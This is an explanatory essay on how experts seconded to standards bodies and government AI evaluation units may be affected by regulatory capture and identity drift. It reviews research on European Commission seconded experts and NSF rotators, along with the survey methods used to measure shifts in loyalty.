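# Capture and identity drift among experts seconded to standards bodies and government AI evaluation units

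## What is a secondment, and what do capture and identity drift mean?

A secondment is a temporary placement in another organisation, after which the employer expects the person to return. Governments, universities and companies use secondments to borrow skills they lack and to give their own staff experience elsewhere. Secondments matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because experts employed elsewhere do much of the work of checking it. Standards bodies, which publish agreed technical rules for products and processes, rely on committee members paid by other organisations. Government evaluation units, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test AI models and need people who know how companies build them. Outside assessors may also work temporarily inside those companies.

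Seconded experts have ties to more than one organisation, and observers worry that these ties will bias their judgement. One worry is capture, in which a public body's decisions come to serve those it oversees. Another is identity drift, a gradual change in which group a person thinks of as "we". The two can occur together or separately.

### Secondment

The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) sets out fairly typical terms. It calls the permanent employer the "home" organisation (more plainly, the sender); the organisation where the person works in the meantime is the host. Four questions show what changes in a secondment and what stays the same: who pays the person, who directs the daily work, who appraises it, and where the person goes next.

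Under the Welsh terms, an incoming secondee stays on the sender's payroll, and the Welsh Government repays the cost on invoice. A Welsh Government line manager oversees the work, manages performance as the agreement provides, and keeps the sender informed. The secondee receives no Welsh Government pay award and may not apply for its internally advertised jobs. The placement normally lasts up to two years and cannot exceed four. A Welsh official on an outward placement who wins a permanent job with the host must resign from the Welsh Government to take it. The host therefore directs the secondee's daily work, but most of the secondee's career still depends on the sender. The UK Civil Service has similar terms for people seconded into it from outside. They usually keep their own employer's pension and pay awards, and the department reimburses the employer.

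The organisation named on a secondee's payslip may not be the one that bears the cost. According to the government guidance *Civil Service secondments and loans*, a loan between two UK departments usually moves both the pay and the terms of employment to the host. The University of Exeter distinguishes a secondment from a business trip by whether the person works for the host, under its instruction and for its purposes. This test is important for AI because neither a company's delegate on a standards committee nor an evaluator inside an AI company meets it.

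| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who appraises it | Where the person goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official on loan to an international body | Home administration, often with an allowance from the host | Host | Host superiors for the tasks; home administration for the career | Home administration |
| Company employee on loan to a ministry or evaluation unit | Company, often with repayment by the host | Host | Host manager, who keeps the company informed | Company |
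| Employee whose firm pays for standards committee work | Firm | Firm, within the committee's procedures | Firm | The same job, which the person never left |
| Evaluator inside an AI company | Evaluator's own organisation | Evaluator's own organisation, within the access the company grants | Evaluator's own organisation | Own organisation |

These are the usual answers, but some contracts differ. For instance, an AI company might pay an outside organisation for the evaluator's time. The company would then be funding the person who assesses it, even though the evaluator's payslip came from elsewhere.

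The European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), as amended in 2010, show how an international body can try to secure the loyalty of officials whose salaries someone else pays. Experts had to have worked for their employer for at least twelve months and to remain in its service throughout the secondment. They could not seek or take instructions from any outside government or organisation, or fill middle or senior management posts, and only the Commission could approve the results of their work. With limited exceptions, they had to come from public administrations or intergovernmental organisations rather than companies, because the Commission did not want private interests to compromise its independence. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission* reports that seconded experts develop little enduring loyalty to the Commission.

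Committee work in a standards body differs from both kinds of loan because the firm continues to direct its employee. A committee may ask its members to speak as individual experts, but the firm still pays them, reviews their performance and decides whether they attend the next meeting. Embedded evaluators, much discussed among AI companies in 2026, work on an AI company's premises but for someone else's purposes, so they resemble visiting inspectors more than secondees.

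A permanent move between employers also differs from a secondment. When someone resigns from an AI company to join an evaluation unit, the unit pays and manages her, and she has no post waiting at the old firm. Such moves between overseers and industry are usually known as the revolving door, and they can be common. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) reports that about half of the supervisors at the Dutch financial authorities came from the financial industry. Someone who moves permanently may hope to go back, and the hope may affect her work, but a secondee's return is a term of the agreement.

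### Capture

The modern theory of capture usually starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers have firmly associated it with him.

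Stigler tested the argument on the maximum weights that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so they had most to gain from tight limits in states where the average rail haul was short. Farmers with trucks wanted looser limits. Stigler regressed the limits in 48 states on the number of farm trucks, the average length of rail haul and the quality of the roads. All three had the expected sign, and together they accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern is consistent with economic interests having shaped the rules.

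Whether it establishes that story is another question. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring the purpose of a rule from the identity of those who gain by it. Almost any rule redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture then has three things to establish:

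- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railway president in 1892 advising him not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission later did.

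Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but think the more common error at present is diagnosing capture where there is none.

The test for capture needs some adaptation for AI. Evaluation units mostly test and report, so the "policy" that shifts would be a choice of test, a pass mark, or the wording of a finding. The public interest also has to be defined. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed, but a unit without a detailed statute would have to use its published mission. Intent is still required. A company meets that requirement if it lends an engineer in order to soften a test, but not if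 it lends the same engineer because the unit asked for help.

James Kwak, a law professor, thinks that explanations based on material self-interest miss a good deal of the influence on regulators. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes three channels for this influence. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people in their social circle (relationships). No bribe or threat is necessary, and the regulator may sincerely believe that she is serving the public.

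The evidence for these channels comes largely from experiments outside regulation. Officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although platoons had been assigned at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the label at random. Results like these make it plausible that an official would give a familiar or prestigious company the benefit of the doubt. They do not show that this changed any particular decision, and Kwak says that in most cases proof will be impossible. Kwak conceded this again in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), explaining that regulatory decisions have too many causes at once.

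Scholars disagree about when cultural influence counts as capture. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same three requirements as any other kind, so shared assumptions count only if firms set out to create them and the public is harmed as a result. Kwak keeps the word "capture" because the outcome can be the same, but he accepts that his mechanisms also operate where the industry's position is a reasonable view of the public interest. It seems best to treat cultural capture as a channel of influence, and to call a body captured only if it passes Carpenter and Moss's stricter test.

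### Identity drift

Identity drift happens when the organisation or group a person identifies with changes over time. The idea is based on social identity theory, from psychology, which holds that people get part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to, and that they belong to several at once.

Veltrop and de Haan measured such identities among staff at two Dutch financial supervisory authorities. They asked separately how strongly staff identified with the financial sector, the supervisory profession and their employer. For example, they asked whether staff speaking of the sector would "usually say 'we' rather than 'they'". Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.17). Those who identified more with the industry also reported lower job performance, but only if they identified weakly with the supervisory profession.

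The study is useful mainly because it separates loyalties that people tend to lump together. It is weak evidence of capture, because it measured performance by asking supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them, and a poor rating is not the same as leniency towards banks. A single survey also cannot show drift, since a supervisor who says "we" when talking about the banks may have done so on her first day. Differences that exist before a placement, because of who applied or was chosen, are selection, while changes that come from working in the host organisation are socialisation. A group's average view can also shift through attrition, when people with a particular view leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

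Capture can happen without identity drift. A firm can bribe an official or threaten the agency with litigation, and an official who dislikes the firm may still give way. An agency can also depend on a firm for information it cannot check.

Identity drift can also occur without capture. A person may come to identify with the host but still apply the same tests, or may have no say in the final decision. They may also drift towards a profession whose norms favour strictness. If loyalty shifts only because people share an office, the industry has done nothing deliberate, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, even if the work suffers.

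### Which direction is the worrying one?

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In one, an AI company lends an engineer to a government evaluation unit for a year. The company keeps paying her and holds her job open. The unit's manager sets her tasks, including designing tests that the unit will run on her own company's next model. In the other, an independent testing organisation places an evaluator at the same company for four months. His organisation pays him and will judge his report. The company gives him a desk and access to its systems, and its staff are available to explain any odd results.

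The fear about the engineer is that she will go on seeing the world as her company does, knowing that the company will decide her next promotion. If she came to think of the unit as "we", most people would count the placement a success. The evaluator, by contrast, arrives with the right loyalty, and the fear is that he will lose it over four months of lunches with the people whose work he is assessing.

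Kwak reports an incident that illustrates the evaluator's risk. Large American banks have regulators who work on site. In 2010, when staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited one bank, an executive mistook one of these on-site regulators for a visitor and introduced himself. The regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." People who worry about on-site evaluators have this kind of remark in mind, though it doesn't show how strictly the regulator examined the bank.

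A finding that loyalty to the host increased would therefore be reassuring about the engineer but alarming about the evaluator. Similarly, if working somewhere does change people, a longer placement should ease the worry about her and deepen the worry about him. Even if the engineer's loyalties changed, she would still have the incentive that comes with going back to her employer.

Experts might also feel attached to something other than their sender or host, such as the AI industry in general or the profession of testing systems.

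| Leaning | The engineer in the evaluation unit | The evaluator in the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Goes easy on her own company's model and is stricter with its rivals | Protects his organisation's methods and reputation, perhaps by overstating what it found |
| Host | Adopts the unit's standards and defends them against her company | Accepts the company's explanations too readily and softens his report |
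| Industry | Goes easy on every company and sees testing mainly as a burden | Judges the company by what its competitors do instead of by the agreed threshold |
| Profession | Applies the same test to every model and publishes the method where she can | Reports what other specialists could reproduce, whoever dislikes it |

Some of these leanings produce the same behaviour. If the engineer wrote a mild report on her own company's model, that would fit either loyalty to the sender or sympathy with the whole industry, and only her treatment of rival models could distinguish the two. The report might also be mild because the model did well.

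## Do seconded officials change, or did they already agree with the host?

Staff who have spent years in an organisation often share its outlook more than newcomers do. The work may have changed their minds, but the same gap would appear if nobody had changed and the doubters had left. To find out whether secondments cause identity drift, researchers have to separate socialisation from selection and attrition, and few have had the data to do it.

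Much of the evidence on secondees concerns the seconded national experts whom governments lend to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). The Commission expects its staff to put the common European interest above that of their own country, an outlook that researchers call supranational. An expert who holds this outlook may have acquired it at the Commission or held it before arriving.

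### One gap, three possible causes

Suppose a host measures loyalty on a scale from 1 (entirely to the sender) to 7 (entirely to the host). Forty secondees arrive with an average score of 4.0. The twenty who later leave early started at an average of 3.4. The twenty who stay started at 4.6 and average 4.9 after three years. By then a new group has arrived, also averaging 4.0.

A survey on that day would find a gap of 0.9 between the veterans and the newcomers. Attrition accounts for 0.6 of it, because the people who stayed were already 0.6 above their intake's average when they arrived. The remaining 0.3 is the change in their views. Someone who saw the survey but not the earlier records would probably credit the host with three times its actual influence.

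Selection doesn't contribute to that gap, because both groups started from the same average. It does contribute when veterans are compared with officials who never applied for a secondment. If those officials average 3.5, the veterans are 1.4 points above them, and 0.5 of that difference existed before the secondments began. Selection can also hide a change. If the host had recently begun to pick enthusiasts and the new group had arrived at 4.5, the gap between veterans and newcomers would have been only 0.4, even though the veterans had changed just as much.

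Selection, attrition and socialisation need different remedies. A host worried about selection should look at who applies and who chooses among the applicants, while one worried about attrition should find out why dissenters leave. Limiting how long officials serve addresses socialisation but would do little about selection or attrition.

### How researchers measure a change of loyalty

Each of the usual research designs removes some of these explanations and leaves others standing.

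| Design | What it compares | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey | Newcomers and veterans on one date | That a gap exists | How much of the gap is selection, attrition or socialisation |
| Repeated survey of the same people | Each person with her own earlier answers | How far those who stayed have changed | Whether the host caused the change or something else did |
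| Follow-up after return | The same person during and after the placement | Whether a change lasts | What she thought before she arrived, unless someone asked her then |
| Random assignment | People whom a lottery sends to the host and people it sends elsewhere | The average effect of the placement | Whether volunteers would react in the same way, and what happens if many drop out |

Single surveys are by far the most common design. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018) observed in *Do International Institutions Matter?* that virtually all existing studies of socialisation in international organisations relied on them. Researchers typically checked whether people who had served longer had warmer attitudes, the comparison that misleads in the example above. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned officials to the Commission, though experimenters have randomly assigned experts to one side of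 a dispute.

The wording of the questions matters as much as the design. The best-known measure of identification is a set of six statements that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as one that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult. The item about saying "we" rather than "they", which Veltrop and de Haan put to Dutch financial supervisors, is another of the six.

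Studies of Commission staff mostly measure roles or opinions rather than identity. Some cover how far officials act as representatives of the Commission and how far as representatives of their governments. Others cover opinions, such as whether the Commission should become the government of the EU. An official can act for the Commission, or want it to be stronger, without identifying with it. A Swedish official might act for the Commission all day because that is her job, and feel nothing in particular when a newspaper attacks it. Or she might have wanted a stronger Commission since she was a student, and still think of herself as a Swede on loan.

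Getting a large enough sample is also difficult, especially for small organisations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a repeated survey of the same people, they need about (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, where d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the individual shifts. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation, a host would need about 32 people who answered both times. If half the original group left between surveys, it would have to start with 64. A single survey comparing newcomers with veterans would need about 63 people in each group.

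Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. If individual changes in the invented example had a standard deviation of one point, the host would need nearly 90 people to detect the real change of 0.3 points, but it had only 20. Many AI evaluation units have fewer than 32 secondees, so a unit that surveyed them and found no significant drift would learn very little about whether they had changed.

### Officials on loan to the Commission

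Seconded national experts were long suspected of serving as Trojan horses for their governments. Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian political scientist, was among the first to ask the experts themselves. *Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal, 2005) reported a postal survey sent to 125 experts, of whom 71 replied, and interviews with 22. Most were Swedes or Norwegians. Trondal (2006) is the journal version.

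Trondal examined whether experts leaned towards their home government, the Commission as a whole, the department where they worked, or their profession. The home government came last on nearly every measure. Only 9% of the experts had frequent contact with their own government, and several complained that their ministry had forgotten them. One interviewee said that nationality was interesting only over a cup of coffee. When asked how other seconded experts behaved, the interviewees mostly described them as independent experts or representatives of a department.

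None of this shows that the Commission changed them. Trondal also asked the experts what they had thought of European cooperation before they came, and a large majority remembered already being in favour of it. About half (52%) said their view had not changed since. Most of those whose view had changed had become more favourable. Experts who had served longer were more likely to report such a shift, with a correlation of 0.33, which means that length of service accounted for about a tenth of the variation in reported change.

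That correlation is the study's main sign of socialisation, but it could also arise because experts who were warming to the Commission extended their stay. The answers also depend on memory. A person who has gradually become more pro-European may sincerely believe that she always was, which would hide a real change. Trondal did not claim that the results held for seconded experts in general. The safest conclusion is that selection was strong in this group and that any later change was modest.

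Trondal (2007) used regressions to explain why some experts saw their role as supranational. This view was associated with three factors: socialisation inside the Commission, the way the Commission is organised, and a mismatch between its organisation and that of the home administration. The reasoning behind the third is that people in unfamiliar surroundings cannot fall back on old habits. An engineer who moved from a company's testing team to a government one might find the work so similar that she kept her old habits. However, the regressions have the same problems as the survey answers they rely on, and controlling for length of service does not correct for the absence of people who have left.

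In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, two Dutch researchers, Semin Suvarierol and Caspar van den Berg, adapted Trondal's questions for experts from the Netherlands. Of the 62 Dutch experts then at the Commission, 46 replied. The researchers also traced 51 of the 91 who had served in roughly the previous five years, and 44 of those replied. They interviewed 28 of the 90 respondents for more detail.

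These experts kept in much closer contact with home than the Scandinavians did. Just over half of those still serving used their Dutch network every week, and about as many sent written information to their home organisation every month. Some described themselves as an "antenna" or a "resonance box" for their ministry, and the word "infiltrator" also came up. Yet they said the Dutch government gave them no instructions and insisted that they were loyal to the Commission.

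Several interviewees said the Netherlands still had influence through its secondees because they thought like Dutch officials. One explained that an expert facing a real policy problem first falls back on routines learned at home and only gradually comes to see the problem from a wider European perspective. If so, drafts written in the early months would reflect national habits even if the expert did not want to favour anyone. This seems to be the study's most useful observation for people worried about secondees from AI companies. A company engineer who designs a test in her first month will probably design the kind she knows, and asking about her loyalties would not reveal this.

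### Loyalty after the return home

If working in the Commission had changed the experts' loyalties, the change should have lasted after they left. *The Compound Machinery of Government* pools surveys by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol to examine this. The table gives the share of its respondents who reported fairly strong or very strong loyalty to each body.

| Loyalty to | Nordic experts, serving | Dutch experts, serving | Dutch experts, after leaving |
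|---|---|---|---|
| State or administration at home | 9% | 33% | 72% |
| National government at home | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| The Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
| Their Commission department | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| The EU system as a whole | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Their profession or area of expertise | 77% | 71% | 81% |

Loyalty to the Commission was much lower among Dutch experts who had left than among those still there, and loyalty to the administration at home was more than twice as high. Trondal and colleagues concluded that socialisation had little lasting effect. In their view, people become attached to the organisation they currently work in, even when another one pays them. If they are right, a host has less reason to worry about the sender's influence during the placement, but is unlikely to win lasting loyalty.

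Loyalty to the EU system, by contrast, was slightly higher among those who had left, and the paper describes it as sticky. But each Dutch group had only about 40 to 46 people, so the seven-point difference amounts to about three respondents and could easily be chance. The 28-point fall in loyalty to the Commission is too large to dismiss as chance. The figures suggest that the experts' support for European integration changed little, as one would expect if they had held it before they went.

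A larger weakness is that the two Dutch groups consisted of different people, each surveyed once, so the study did not track anyone's views from secondment to return. The former experts had gone to Brussels earlier and may have been less attached to the Commission all along. The researchers found them by word of mouth, and 40 of the 91 never received a questionnaire. The pooled article counts 51 former experts, but the Dutch chapter gives 51 as the number contacted and 44 as the number who replied.

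Changes in the experts' contact with their ministries do not explain why those still serving were less loyal to home than those who had finished. Suvarierol and van den Berg thought that this contact had increased in recent years, which should have made those still serving more loyal.

Suvarierol and van den Berg found that 27 of the 43 former Commission experts who gave their current job worked for their old employer. Three had moved to the Commission or another international body, and the rest worked elsewhere in the public or private sector or had retired. The loyalty figures include all of these people. If the experts most enthusiastic about Europe were the least likely to return to their old employer, a survey of only those who returned would exaggerate how fast enthusiasm fades.

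The wording of the question probably contributed too. Respondents had to say to whom they felt loyal "in your current function". A tax official back in The Hague has little reason to name a department in Brussels, whatever she learned there, so her answer reflects her current job as much as her identity.

### The survey of all 1,098 experts

Nearly all the experts in the samples so far came from the Nordic countries or the Netherlands. In early 2011 researchers sent a web survey to all 1,098 seconded national experts then working in the Commission, and about 400 answered. *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) used the survey to study what makes experts more or less independent of their governments.

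Experts rated how far they acted as a representative of the Commission and, separately, of their country's government. Subtracting the second score from the first gave a measure of independence, with a number above zero for those who leaned towards the Commission. In a similar pair of questions, experts rated how much weight they gave to the interests of each when they put forward a proposal. On both measures, they leaned towards the Commission more often than towards their own government.

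Subtracting one attachment score from the other gives a zero both to an expert who feels strongly bound to both sides and to one who feels bound to neither, though they would probably behave quite differently in a dispute. This matters here because experts from federal countries such as Germany reported weaker attachment to both their country and the Commission. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys suggested that these officials might feel loyal to their region, but the survey had no question that could confirm it.

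The researchers expected experts who planned to return to their old employer to be less independent, because they would take care not to offend it. They found only weak support for this. How the Commission treated the experts mattered more. Those who felt they were treated like permanent staff acted more in line with the Commission than those who felt set apart.

Inviting secondees to the same meetings as everyone else and giving them the same access may well be an easy way for a host to win their loyalty, but loyalty could also make secondees feel more included. An expert who already identifies with the Commission is likely to notice how it includes her, while one who keeps her distance may be more likely to see slights. A survey that measures loyalty and the feeling of inclusion at the same time can't show which came first. A host could find out by changing how it treats some secondees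 and comparing them with the others.

Murdoch and Trondal (2013), in *Contracted Government*, concluded that the Commission's contracted staff seem mainly loyal to the institution they formally serve, and explained this by the staff's main affiliation and the Commission's internal organisation. *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?* (2012), which drew on the 2011 survey, examined whether experts act for the Commission because they benefit from it or because they have slipped into the role without much thought. It found that both motives often operate in the same person, in a mixture that depends on education, time in the organisation and how new the expert is to such work. Loyalty based on calculation should disappear when the incentives change, while habitual loyalty might last somewhat longer. Researchers cannot tell the two apart with a questionnaire that asks only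 whose side a person is on.

*Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) gives the clearest sign that experts bring views with them from home. It compared the experts with the countries they came from. The experts' backgrounds did not resemble those of the EU population, but the way they saw their role did reflect their countries. Experts from countries that prefer to keep powers at national level were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government.

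Experts from every country work in the same Commission, so it is hard to see how working there could have produced that pattern. The cause must lie in their home countries. Sceptical governments may choose officials who will speak for them, or keep in closer touch with them after they leave. Or perhaps the officials grew up and built their careers in a place where that view is normal. The difference between selection by the sender and socialisation at home matters a good deal to a host, because a government that picks its representatives on purpose comes much closer to the deliberate action that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

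### Permanent officials: Hooghe against the two-wave survey

Research on the Commission's permanent staff can help answer this question because they have had far longer to change than seconded officials. If decades at the Commission barely change people's views, a secondment of two or three years is unlikely to. The two studies usually contrasted on this point reached opposite headline conclusions.

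The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe surveyed the European Commission's most senior permanent officials in 1996 and again in 2002. She received replies from 105 of 204 officials in the first survey and 93 of 230 in the second, and pooled them. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe 2005) asks why these officials supported supranational government as strongly as they did. None of those surveyed in 2002 described their identity as purely national, compared with about 42% of the European public.

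In Hooghe's theory, self-selection and selective recruitment raise officials' support for the organisation's norms at the time they join, while socialisation changes that support over their years of service. If most officials already agree with the norms when they join, support may therefore be high but change little with length of service.

Hooghe found almost no relationship between length of service and support for supranational government. On a scale from 1 to 7, each extra year of service went with an increase of 0.014 in support, which was not statistically different from zero. At that rate, an official who began as a neutral 4 would need 71 years to become a mild supporter at 5. Officials' experience at home mattered far more. Those from federal countries, where citizens are used to sharing power between levels of government, were much more supportive than those from centralised ones.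 With everything else held at its average, the predicted score was 3.8 for officials from nearly the least federal background and 5.7 for those from nearly the most federal. Party ideology, time in a national civil service and whether the country gained financially from the EU also had some effect.

Hooghe attributed the officials' views mainly to socialisation in their own countries. Her study is sometimes taken as proof of selection, but it could not show whether people with such views were then more likely to apply, or the Commission more likely to hire them, because it included no rejected applicants and nobody who could have applied but did not. Hooghe pointed out that answering the question would require comparing successful applicants with the first group and all applicants with the second.

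An important exception was the 78 officials who had joined before they were thirty. Among them, each year of service went with an increase of 0.077, more than five times the general rate. At that rate, moving from 4 to 5 would take about thirteen years. Hooghe's explanation is that new experiences affect people more when they have few earlier ones to compete with. But these figures compare different people with different lengths of service, so attrition could account for part of the increase. Young recruits who never warmed to the Commission might have left before they reached the senior posts she surveyed.

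Murdoch and colleagues addressed this weakness by comparing people with themselves. They used two large surveys of the Commission's permanent administrators, with 1,901 replies in 2008 and 2,209 in 2014. Both surveys were anonymous, so the researchers looked for respondents who matched exactly on age, sex, nationality, education, department and the year they joined. They found 165 matches, about 9% of the 2008 respondents, and nobody had more than one match. This method almost certainly paired most people correctly.

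The measure averaged two opinions on a five-point scale: whether the Commission should become the government of the EU, and whether the member states should be the EU's central players. Most people's answers changed little over the six years. The changes leaned slightly towards more support for the Commission, but the authors called this tendency very weak.

The researchers also made use of a reorganisation at the Commission, which had broken up or merged several departments between the two surveys without much consultation of the staff. If socialisation depends on stable surroundings, it should weaken in the reorganised departments and continue elsewhere. The researchers therefore compared the change among reorganised staff with the change among everyone else, a method known as difference-in-differences. Measuring each person against her own earlier answers removes fixed differences between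 people, and comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected all staff equally, such as the financial crisis. They concluded that international institutions do influence the values of those who work in them, and that age at entry and gender affect how strongly.

The method is stronger than Hooghe's, but it answers a slightly different question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that undisturbed staff moved from 3.5 to 3.6 while reorganised staff fell from 3.5 to 3.2. The two changes would differ by 0.4, but three-quarters of that would come from staff becoming less favourable to the Commission after an unwelcome reorganisation, and only a quarter from undisturbed staff growing closer to it. Such a result shows that events at work can change officials' opinions. It is weaker evidence that ordinary service draws people towards the host, which is what socialisation usually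 suggests and what people fear or hope for in secondments.

Response rates were also low, at 13.6% and 20.8%. Matching excluded anyone who had left the Commission or changed department, so the study covers only people who stayed. This rightly removes attrition from the estimate of change, but it leaves unknown how the people excluded differed. By 2008 the average respondent had already served for more than ten years. If most change happens in the first months, as some theories of socialisation predict, both surveys came too late to record it.

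The two studies are closer on the size of the effect than their titles suggest. Both found that the typical official's views changed little over several years and that age at entry made a difference. Hooghe concluded from the small average effect that socialisation was not the main source of supranational views. Murdoch and colleagues showed that the effect was not zero, or at least that opinions were not fixed. Where an official comes from still predicts her views better than how long she has been in Brussels.

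Hooghe's general rate would add less than 0.06 points to a secondee's score over a four-year placement, and the rate for young recruits would add only about 0.3. Most secondees are not young recruits. The Dutch experts were 40 on average when they arrived, and about half stayed for two years or less. These estimates assume steady change, but newcomers' views may not change steadily. Hooghe looked for faster change among newcomers and did not find it, but those newcomers were senior officials, who are hardly typical beginners. No study measured the seconded experts' views both before they arrived and at the end of their placements, so a rapid early shift remains possible.

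Murdoch and colleagues borrow a distinction between two kinds of socialisation that can reconcile a small change in opinions with the large differences in loyalty between serving and returned experts. People either replace their old values with new ones, which is the deeper kind, or keep their old values and adopt the group's norms only while they belong to it. Seconded experts fit the shallower kind better. They arrive with fairly settled opinions about Europe, take the Commission's side while they work there, and transfer most of that loyalty when they move on.

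### From loyalty to decisions

All these studies rely on what officials said about themselves or their colleagues. None examined a draft law to see whom it favoured. Respondents knew that the rules required them to act only in the Commission's interest, so anyone who had done otherwise had reason not to say so. Trondal and colleagues acknowledged that officials might underreport representing their own countries for this reason.

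One of their own interviewees, a former Dutch expert, said that he had been an independent expert and, in the same sentence, that his head of unit in the Commission had used him to leak information to his Dutch organisation. He could truthfully have ticked "independent" on a questionnaire, but his conduct did not match that label. He was following his host's wishes when he passed the information to his sender, so it is not obvious which side the leak served.

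Strictness towards the sending department is just as hard to interpret. Another Dutch expert sometimes had to assess documents from his own department at home. He criticised them, and his colleagues there resented it, but he believed he had done them a favour because some of the documents would otherwise have made no progress in the Commission. An observer who counted his objections would have judged him tough on his department, even though the objections may have improved its chances.

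The surveys also have the least data on the governments that attract the most suspicion. Dutch and Scandinavian experts repeatedly told the researchers that France used its experts far more deliberately than their own countries did, and some said the same of Britain. These reports come from rivals and may be unfair, but Trondal's first survey lists only one French respondent and no British ones, and the Dutch studies by design included neither. The 2011 survey covered every nationality, but nearly two-thirds of the experts did not answer, and an official who took instructions from home would have had more reason than most to ignore it.

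Even an honest answer would not show how much a secondee affected the result, because other people can change her work. Suvarierol and van den Berg noted that superiors may alter an expert's draft before it becomes a proposal, although interviewees thought that its general spirit usually survived. A biased expert might therefore have no effect on the result, while an unbiased one might have a large effect if a whole department adopted her framing of the problem because she wrote it down first.

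To learn about decisions, researchers would have to look at the work itself. They could compare drafts by experts whose country had a stake in the matter with drafts by experts whose country had none, and ask readers who did not know who had written each draft to judge which interests it favoured. An evaluation unit could make a similar comparison on a small scale by giving the same test results to a secondee from the company concerned and to a colleague with no ties to it, asking each for a written finding, and checking over many cases whether the findings consistently differed in the same direction.

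## What do organisations gain by lending staff to government?

An employer's gains from a secondment are easier to observe than the secondee's loyalties, which are hard to establish partly because researchers mostly have to rely on what she says about herself. A university may win more grants, or an accountancy firm may publish a brochure about a tax relief that one of its staff helped to develop. The employer can gain without any disloyalty by the secondee, who could work faithfully for the host for two years, then return and use what she learned to earn her employer a good deal of money.

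Organisations that lend staff can learn how the host makes decisions, make contacts among its staff, influence what it drafts, and win business afterwards. Each of these gains can leave evidence, though the evidence may have another explanation.

| Gain | Where it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the host decides | Colleagues at home make more successful applications, or clients get earlier advice on new rules | The sender was improving anyway, or its staff read the published guidance carefully |
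| Contacts | Meetings and invitations after the secondee has returned | The host consults every large organisation in the field |
| Influence over drafts | Wording or exemptions that suit the sender | The host already agreed with the sender |
| Later business | Contracts, grants or new clients | The sender was the best candidate |

To find out whether an organisation gained from lending staff, researchers need to compare it with similar organisations that lent nobody. An American science funder offers an unusually good opportunity to make this comparison.

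### Academics on loan to the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds American research outside medicine. Since 1970 it has borrowed academics, known as rotators, usually for a year or two. Most work as programme directors, who organise the review of grant proposals and have some discretion over which to fund. In 2016 rotators made up 28% of the agency's scientific workforce. During the loan they cannot submit proposals to the NSF or handle proposals from recent collaborators.

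In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein examined whether a rotator's colleagues at her home institution won more NSF money after she came back. They looked only at colleagues who had won nothing from the NSF in the five years before she left, since they had the most to learn from her, and added up their grants over the five years after her return.

The comparison group came from departments without a returning rotator. The researchers looked mainly at departments ranked just above or below the rotator's in an international league table, and chose those in the same field with similar staff numbers and citation records. From these they picked scientists who resembled the rotator's colleagues. The final sample had 101 colleagues of rotators and 330 comparison scientists, with nearly identical numbers of publications and citations.

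Over the five years, the rotators' colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each from the NSF, compared with $69,169 for the comparison group. After adjusting for remaining differences, the researchers estimated that having a rotator added $138,367 per colleague. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $46,000 to $230,000, so the gain is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. Three other ways of choosing the comparison group gave estimates of about $93,000 to $116,000.

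The length of the loan seems to matter a great deal. When the rotator had been away for less than 16 months, her colleagues gained about $18,000, which could easily be chance. After longer loans, they gained about $245,000. The gain was also larger when the rotator had worked at the university for many years before leaving, and when she and the colleague studied similar topics. *The value of insiders as mentors*, a companion study by Hoenen and Kolympiris, found that early-career colleagues benefited too.

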